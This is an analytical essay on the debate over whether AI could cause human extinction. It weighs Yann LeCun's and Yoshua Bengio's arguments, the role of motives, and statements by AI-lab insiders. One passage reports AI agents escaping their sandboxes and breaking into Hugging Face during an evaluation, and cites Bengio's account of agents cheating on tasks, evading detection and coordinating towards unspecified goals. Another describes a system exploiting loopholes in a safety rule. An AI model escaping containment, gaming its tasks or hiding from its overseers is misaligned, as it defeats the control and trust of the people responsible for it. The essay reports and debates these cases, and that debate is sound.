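Narayanan and Kapoor mostly leave motives out of their dispute with people who expect superintelligence, but Yann LeCun says that many people who work on AI safety have an agenda. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could cause human extinction, and LeCun thinks they are wrong. Bengio has said that he looked away from the danger for years, partly because it was painful to think that his work might do harm.

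In June 2023 LeCun called the idea of an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). Later that month he and Melanie Mitchell argued against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark at the Munk Debates, a public debate series in Toronto. LeCun and Bengio have debated many times since, and Bengio calls him a friend. So LeCun does answer the extinction argument, at least in part. But he often mixes claims about the technology with claims about the people who fear it, and only claims about the technology can show that the argument is wrong.

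### LeCun's claims about the technology

At the Munk Debate, LeCun argued that engineers would give future systems goals and safety limits, and that intelligence alone would not make a machine want to dominate people. He was disputing the second and third steps of the extinction argument.

Bengio's July 2024 essay contains two replies to this kind of claim. The first is that somebody might give an AI a dangerous goal on purpose, since a small minority would welcome rule by machines. The second is that engineers design how a system learns and do not directly choose what it does. Bengio imagines a system with a goal G and a safety rule S, which is open to interpretation because it is written in ordinary language. Nothing goes wrong if the system can easily reach G while respecting every reading of S. Otherwise, it will tend to find a reading that allows it to reach G, much as a company's lawyers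 look for profitable ways to obey only the letter of the law. LeCun could answer that engineers would find such loopholes and close them. The two would then disagree about whether engineers can do that in time, which is more useful to debate than whether the fear is ridiculous.

LeCun also says that the large language models behind today's leading AI systems will never reach humanlike intelligence, as Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January. He thinks reaching it will take a completely different approach, and has founded a company, AMI Labs, to pursue one. According to *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026), the company builds world models, which are systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change and what effects their own actions would have.

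Even if LeCun is right about language models, this doesn't refute the first step of the extinction argument. It means that people will build the capable systems by another route, perhaps his own, which is a reason to expect the danger later or from different machines. The argument also doesn't depend on AI being "humanlike". Language models already outperform most people at much of programming and mathematics, and a system could be dangerous because of what it can do on a computer even if it can't load a dishwasher.

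LeCun's most recent technical claim, made in an interview on 1 October with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, is that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were "doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do". He blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. In the article, LeCun has zero concerns about the recent incidents and is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, though the headline applies "zero concerns" to extinction. Three weeks earlier, Bengio had written in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that agents in such incidents escaped to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated towards "goals nobody had specified".

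LeCun is describing the agents' task, and Bengio is describing the methods they used. OpenAI asked its agents to perform well in an evaluation, but nobody asked them to attack another company. If "exactly what they've been asked" includes the attack, a system can follow its instructions and still do something that would be a crime if a person did it. That is close to Bengio's example of G and S, so LeCun's reading does not make the incident much more reassuring.

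LeCun has a better point when he says the incidents were "totally preventable". A well-built sandbox might have held these agents, so their escape does not show that people cannot contain AI. But the fourth step of the argument only requires that people fail to contain it, and LeCun himself says that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher had made the same complaint that week, calling it one of the main reasons AI might do great harm. LeCun concludes instead that there is no need to worry, but to support that he needs to explain why the labs' security will improve before their systems become much more capable.

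### LeCun's claims about the people who warn

LeCun told Forlini that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". He was referring to effective altruism, which he called "super toxic". He said that its followers inside AI labs suffer from "paranoia" and make poor decisions because of it. He called Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "deluded" and "crazy", and said Amodei was much closer to the movement than he admits. Amodei has denied being an effective altruist, although he and several other Anthropic founders have attended the movement's events.

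LeCun has offered other explanations for such warnings before. While still at Meta, he wrote that Amodei, who was warning about AI while building it, was either "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt" or had a "huge superiority complex", The Decoder reported. In May 2026 he told people not to listen to chief executives, saying they have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell", according to Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026).

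These explanations don't fit together well, because a deluded person believes what he says and a dishonest person doesn't. LeCun also told Forlini that saying AI could kill everyone is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". If he is right, money is a poor explanation for the warnings. His remark in May was partly about forecasts that AI will replace office workers. The commercial interest in those forecasts is obvious, because companies may well pay for software that can do their employees' jobs, but it is harder to see how an AI company gains by telling customers that its software may kill them.

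The remaining explanation for the warnings is delusion. LeCun said that "apparently people are having mental issues", and Forlini adds that, according to the Financial Times, some staff at leading labs and at Britain's AI Security Institute had sought counselling, taken time off or spoken publicly about their distress. The distress is good evidence that their fear is sincere. But people who were right to think their work might kill everyone would be distressed too, so it is no evidence that the fear is unjustified.

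LeCun makes a third kind of claim, about how the warnings affect people. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he says that a small proportion of high school students are "kind of depressed" because they have read that AI will cause extinction. That may well be true, and if so it is a reason to speak carefully to teenagers, but it doesn't show that the extinction argument is wrong.

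### Bengio's account of looking away

Bengio gave his fullest account in August 2023, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He writes that he had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* and understood its argument intellectually, but continued his research, "somehow looking the other way". He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries off, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to seem threatening. He expected society to enjoy large benefits well before any danger arose, and he thought it would be difficult to design safety measures for machines of an unknown kind.

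When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed than critical. He had thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, but he revised his forecast to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence. He signed the pause letter, read more about AI safety, and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

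Bengio thinks feelings matter as well as evidence. He writes that most people want to see themselves as good and their work as useful, and that it hurts to think the work could be "greatly destructive". So they brush the thought aside or take comfort in reassuring arguments. In a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he says he knew some of the arguments but did not take them seriously until he thought about the future of his children and grandchild.

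Bengio was harder on himself in *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), an open letter of 8 October, than in his 2023 account. He wrote that he had minimised his colleagues' arguments and fallen into "the trap of motivated reasoning", believing what he needed to believe to keep doing the work he loved. In the 2023 account he had described distant timelines as a belief he shared with most of his field, but in the letter he wrote that he used to tell himself the risk was remote and that others would fix it in time.

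Both versions can be true. But he wrote the second to persuade researchers to leave their jobs, and a story about a famous scientist who fooled himself suits that purpose better than one about a reasonable forecast that turned out to be wrong.

There are more general reasons for caution about what people say after they change their minds. Someone who now thinks a belief was mistaken will naturally look for a discreditable cause, because good reasons for a false belief are harder to remember as good. People are also poor at knowing why they did something. In a study that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None of them gave its position as the reason. Finally, the researchers who write essays about having looked away are the ones who changed their minds.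 A researcher who examined the argument in 2019 and still rejects it has no such essay to write. (A former believer in AI doom who blamed the old fear on peer pressure would deserve the same caution.)

The most credible part of Bengio's account is that he changed his mind when AI systems improved, even though it was painful. If he had held his earlier view only for comfort, he could have found another comforting argument after ChatGPT. His belief about timelines was therefore probably a real reason for that view and not only an excuse. His case shows that a leading researcher could know the extinction argument for about three years without taking it seriously. It is weaker evidence about why he didn't take it seriously, and even weaker evidence about other people.

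Bengio admits in the 2023 essay that his thinking is probably still biased, and asks people with strong positions on either side to look for the feelings behind their certainty. He is less even-handed in the 2024 essay. There he writes, without giving figures, that arguments for speeding up AI come in many cases from very rich people and corporate lobbies with a financial interest, and that opponents of regulation often have a financial or personal interest too.

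However, Bengio makes these remarks while answering thirteen kinds of objection to taking AI safety seriously, and none of his answers depends on them. Apart from the claims about motives, LeCun's interview with Forlini consists mainly of his claim about sandboxes.

### When a motive is relevant

Motives matter most when a claim rests on somebody's word. Suppose a researcher with no stake in the answer would call AI dangerous 80 per cent of the time if it is dangerous and 20 per cent of the time if it isn't. Her warning is four times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, so a listener should multiply the odds of danger by four.

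Now suppose there is a probability b that an interest decides what she says, and that the interest favours warning. The multiplier becomes

[b + (1 − b) × 0.8] / [b + (1 − b) × 0.2]

With b at one half, this is 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5. A listener who started at 10 per cent would end at about 14 per cent, compared with 31 per cent after a warning from the disinterested researcher. The same reasoning gives the other cases:

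| What the speaker gains from | Multiplier if the speaker says AI is dangerous | Multiplier if the speaker says AI is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 0.25 |
| Warning | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Reassuring | 4 | 0.67 |

The numbers are invented, but two results hold for any value of b below one. First, an interest in warning never lowers the multiplier for a warning below one, so "they profit from fear" is a reason to learn less from the warning, but not to think the danger less likely than before. Second, a statement made against the speaker's own interest is as strong a piece of evidence as the same statement from someone with no stake.

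A motive can also be a reason to suspect that someone has selected the evidence. If a company runs ten safety tests and publishes only the three that went well, the published numbers may all be accurate but give a false overall picture. Asking for the other seven tests is a better remedy than guessing at the company's character.

Motives matter much less once a reader can check the argument. In its reply to Cegłowski, MIRI says that "argument screens off evidence from authority". If someone who looks like a crank gives a good argument, the reader no longer needs to put much weight on how they look. The same is true of a critic who looks like a lobbyist.

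Few readers can check everything in this debate. When staff at AI labs say that unreleased models are improving faster than expected, outsiders have to decide whether to trust them. Most claims in the debate combine steps that anyone can examine with others that rest on somebody's word.

### Interests on both sides

Accusations about money are usually aimed at people who warn about AI. In his October 2023 letter in The Batch, Ng lists people who gain from fear: individuals who get attention and speaking fees, nonprofits that raise money to fight "phantoms", and legislators who attract campaign contributions by acting tough on technology companies. He adds that some large companies want governments to license large AI models because licences would hurt open-source competitors. These incentives are real, but nearly all of them can also discourage people from warning about AI.

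| Interest | How it could favour warning | How it could favour silence or reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Grants and donations | Safety groups raise money to work on the danger | Other AI researchers may fear that public alarm will cost them funding |
| Laboratory hype | A dangerous product sounds powerful | Customers and voters may take fright |
| Regulation | Licences could keep out smaller rivals | Strict limits would also bind the company that asked for them |
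| Equity | Talk of enormous power may raise a company's value | A pause or a ban would lower it |
| New organisations | A safety nonprofit needs donors who are worried | A start-up needs investors and customers who are not |
| Professional standing | Warnings bring attention, and respect from worried colleagues | Colleagues may laugh, and a life's work may start to look harmful |

LeCun and Bengio are both in the fifth row. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI and started with $30 million, according to Fortune's *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction*. LeCun's AMI Labs would benefit if investors came to see language models as a dead end, but would suffer if governments restricted advanced AI.

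LeCun was already arguing for world models in 2022, years before he had a company to build them, and Bengio warned of AI's dangers in 2023, before LawZero existed. In both cases the belief seems to have led to the organisation. This does not fully rule out self-interest, because an interest can sustain a belief that it did not create. LeCun would now have a lot to lose by deciding that language models are enough after all, and Bengio would find it awkward to decide that they are harmless.

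Ng's AI Fund gives him a similar interest, and it also affects his evidence. The high school students he described as apprehensive about AI were taking courses from Kira Learning, a company in the fund's portfolio. They may be typical, but Ng heard about them through a business that loses customers when students avoid AI, so an independent survey of students would be better evidence.

Almost any behaviour seems to fit the charge that AI companies are engaging in hype, and LeCun's explanations of Amodei have the same problem. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report from late September, says Anthropic planned to tell potential investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A cynic could call this a boast about power, but companies also list risks in documents for investors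 to protect themselves if a shareholder later sues, whether or not they are frightened or showing off. The warning is therefore weak evidence about what Anthropic's leaders believe.

### Two explanations of silence

Krueger, the Montreal professor who described why safety researchers avoid academic venues, also tried to explain why AI researchers dismiss the extinction argument. In *Facing AI extinction*, a magazine comment from April 2023, he writes that he knew the argument before 2012 but assumed researchers must have good reasons not to worry. After ten years in the field, he thinks the main reasons are cultural and historical. AI had been through several cycles of hype and disappointment, so researchers stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded and worked on narrower tasks such as driving. When people outside the field raised the worry again, researchers dismissed them as ignorant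 and their fears as science fiction, often without knowing the arguments.

His starting assumption shows how silence can spread. Each newcomer sees that senior people are calm, infers that they have an answer, and stays calm too, which reassures the next one. A field could end up confident in a rebuttal that nobody has written. It could also be calm because many people have good reasons and never bothered to publish them, and the two situations would look much the same from outside.

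Krueger's only evidence is his own experience. If past disappointments explain the dismissals, people who lived through them should be more dismissive than people who arrived later. The AI Impacts data support this slightly, since researchers with five years' experience or less were more sympathetic to alignment research. But highly cited researchers, who tend to be older, gave the worst outcomes about the same chance as everyone else. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun also lived through the same disappointments and now disagree about extinction, so those disappointments cannot explain their disagreement.

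Suspicion of outsiders would be easy to test by giving researchers the same text and telling half of them that a machine learning professor wrote it and the other half that a blogger did. The pilot study by Gates and Burns, in which researchers preferred pieces by people from their own field, gives Krueger some support, but the pieces also differed in content. The evidence for his third cause, ignorance of the arguments, is better but still limited. Field's survey found that many experts did not know the basic terms, though familiarity explained only a little of their disagreement.

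Two years before Krueger's comment, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy sorted sceptics into types in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). They include people with no training in AI safety, AI researchers whose expertise is in something else, professional sceptics, people who have not read the literature, and people who have met only weak versions of the argument. Others have a conflict of interest because their careers, funding or stock options depend on AI development continuing without obstruction. Yampolskiy adds several biases that affect almost everyone, including optimism about their own risks and a preference for information that confirms existing beliefs. He also quotes another researcher's suggestion that machines cleverer than people threaten our sense of self-worth, which would make their dangers unpleasant to accept.

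Yampolskiy says that sceptics are very smart and ethical, but he compares AI risk denial to climate change denial and speaks of a "scientific consensus of the AI Safety community". That consensus is not much like the one on climate change, because people mostly join the AI safety community when they are already worried, so their agreement partly results from who joined.

He writes that an expert on cement isn't necessarily an expert on where to put emergency exits. That is fair, and it means that a Turing Award doesn't settle the matter in favor of either LeCun or Bengio. But the same point applies to AI safety researchers, because the last step of the extinction argument concerns epidemics, weapons and power grids, and they have no special expertise in those.

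The classification sorts possible causes but does not measure how common each one is. One anecdote comes close to direct evidence. After two authors published a paper on how someone might deliberately design a malicious AI, some senior researchers contacted them, worried that it might hurt the development and funding of AI research. If that is accurate, at least a few senior researchers wanted less public discussion of a danger for reasons unrelated to whether it was real. Yampolskiy does not say who they were or how many.

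He also compares the AI industry to tobacco companies, which denied for years that cigarettes were harmful. Historians can be confident about those companies' motives because lawsuits uncovered internal documents in which they acknowledged the harm. Nobody has produced similar evidence about researchers who reject the extinction argument. In September 2026 a researcher did describe a gap between private and public statements, but among people who believe the argument.

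### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He resigned on 8 September. In a post quoted in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", and that he had heard the same people express fear in private.

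If companies exaggerated the danger to impress investors, as the charge of hype holds, their leaders should sound more frightened in public than in private. Coxon reports that they sound more frightened in private. He is one witness, he named nobody in that post, and other people can't check what he heard. A defender of the hype theory could also say that a mild public warning appeals to investors more than open terror. But Coxon was leaving the industry, so he had less to gain from a high valuation than his former colleagues, though he did gain a great deal of attention.

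Others soon spoke under their own names. VandeHei and Allen report that Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10 per cent and said Anthropic does not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising more capable systems, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected nine such statements within about three days. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI did not know what probability to give literal extinction but called the pace of development "frankly terrifying". Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, confirmed that many researchers there think they are building something that could kill everyone.

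*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who had discussed bias in the AI Impacts survey, said he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. At the end of the month, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post described video statements that the nonprofit Palisade Research had gathered from current and former staff. In one, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10 per cent or more, which he called "ridiculously high".

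People rarely form a view about human extinction overnight, so most of these researchers must have held theirs before Coxon posted, but something kept at least some of them from saying it so plainly. Zeteo asks what took them so long, and a likely answer is that nobody wanted to go first. Agreeing is much less conspicuous once one person has resigned over an opinion and the post has spread widely.

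Another, less flattering explanation is that the employees who spoke up were not contradicting their managers or, by then, the public mood. OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, had said only days earlier that AI was entering a frightening phase, and Amodei published an essay that month calling for the industry to slow down. Several of the employees also worked in safety, so they were always likely to be worried.

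The statements' value as evidence also depends on what the speakers stood to lose. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground" for a 1 per cent better chance of survival, and Zeteo asked in reply whether he and his colleagues would do so once the company went public. Thomas gave up nothing by making the offer, whereas Coxon gave up a job. The staff in the Palisade videos said their concern was sincere and not marketing, but they would probably say the same if it were marketing.

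The statements also came from the people most willing to make them. AI companies employ thousands of people, and a researcher at Anthropic who thought Coxon was talking nonsense had little reason to say so that week. Nine statements, or even a hundred, cannot show what share of the staff agrees. Marks's remark about seniority would matter if it were right, because senior staff usually hold the most equity and know the most about unreleased models. But it is one manager's impression, and Anthropic's founders included people who were worried from the start.

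The episode shows fairly well that a person can believe the extinction argument and still keep building AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon did not call the safety work at either company fake. He said it was too weak for the pressure on it, and that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they think a competitor would move faster if they stopped. According to Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, he also said that Anthropic was racing to be first because it believed it was the only responsible lab. This is close to what LeCun meant by a superiority complex. LeCun and Coxon agree about how Anthropic sees itself but disagree completely about whether AI is likely to kill anyone, so Anthropic's view of itself does little to settle how dangerous AI is.

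Krueger gives an example of where such incentives lead. Many people, he writes, might release a system that was 99 per cent likely to bring them enormous wealth and power, despite a 1 per cent risk that it would break free and kill everyone. If 100 developers each took that gamble, and the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one system would kill everyone would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

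Every developer could be sincere about the 1 per cent. The staff in the Palisade videos describe a smaller version of the same pressure when they say AI labs celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution.

We can infer little from this about academics who reject the extinction argument and decline to answer it. The lab researchers softened their words about an argument they believed, whereas academic sceptics don't believe it and usually have no press office to please and no shares in an AI company. Anyone who infers from Coxon's post that the sceptics are also hiding their fear is assuming that they are afraid.

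Speaking about academia, Bengio told University Affairs in *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’* that many people were worried about the risks before 2023 but did not speak up "for fear of being judged". Their silence may have made the field look more sceptical than it was, but it does not explain why outspoken people like LeCun disagree with them.

An experiment could measure how much of the silence comes from fear of judgement. Researchers would all estimate the risk of extinction, but a random half would be told beforehand that their answers would be published with their names. Lower estimates from the named group would mean that some worried people were hiding their concern, while higher ones would mean that some sceptics were hiding their doubts, which is just as possible at a company whose leaders talk about extinction. The AI Impacts surveys come close, because they collected anonymous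 estimates from thousands of researchers, but nobody can compare those estimates with what the same people say in public.
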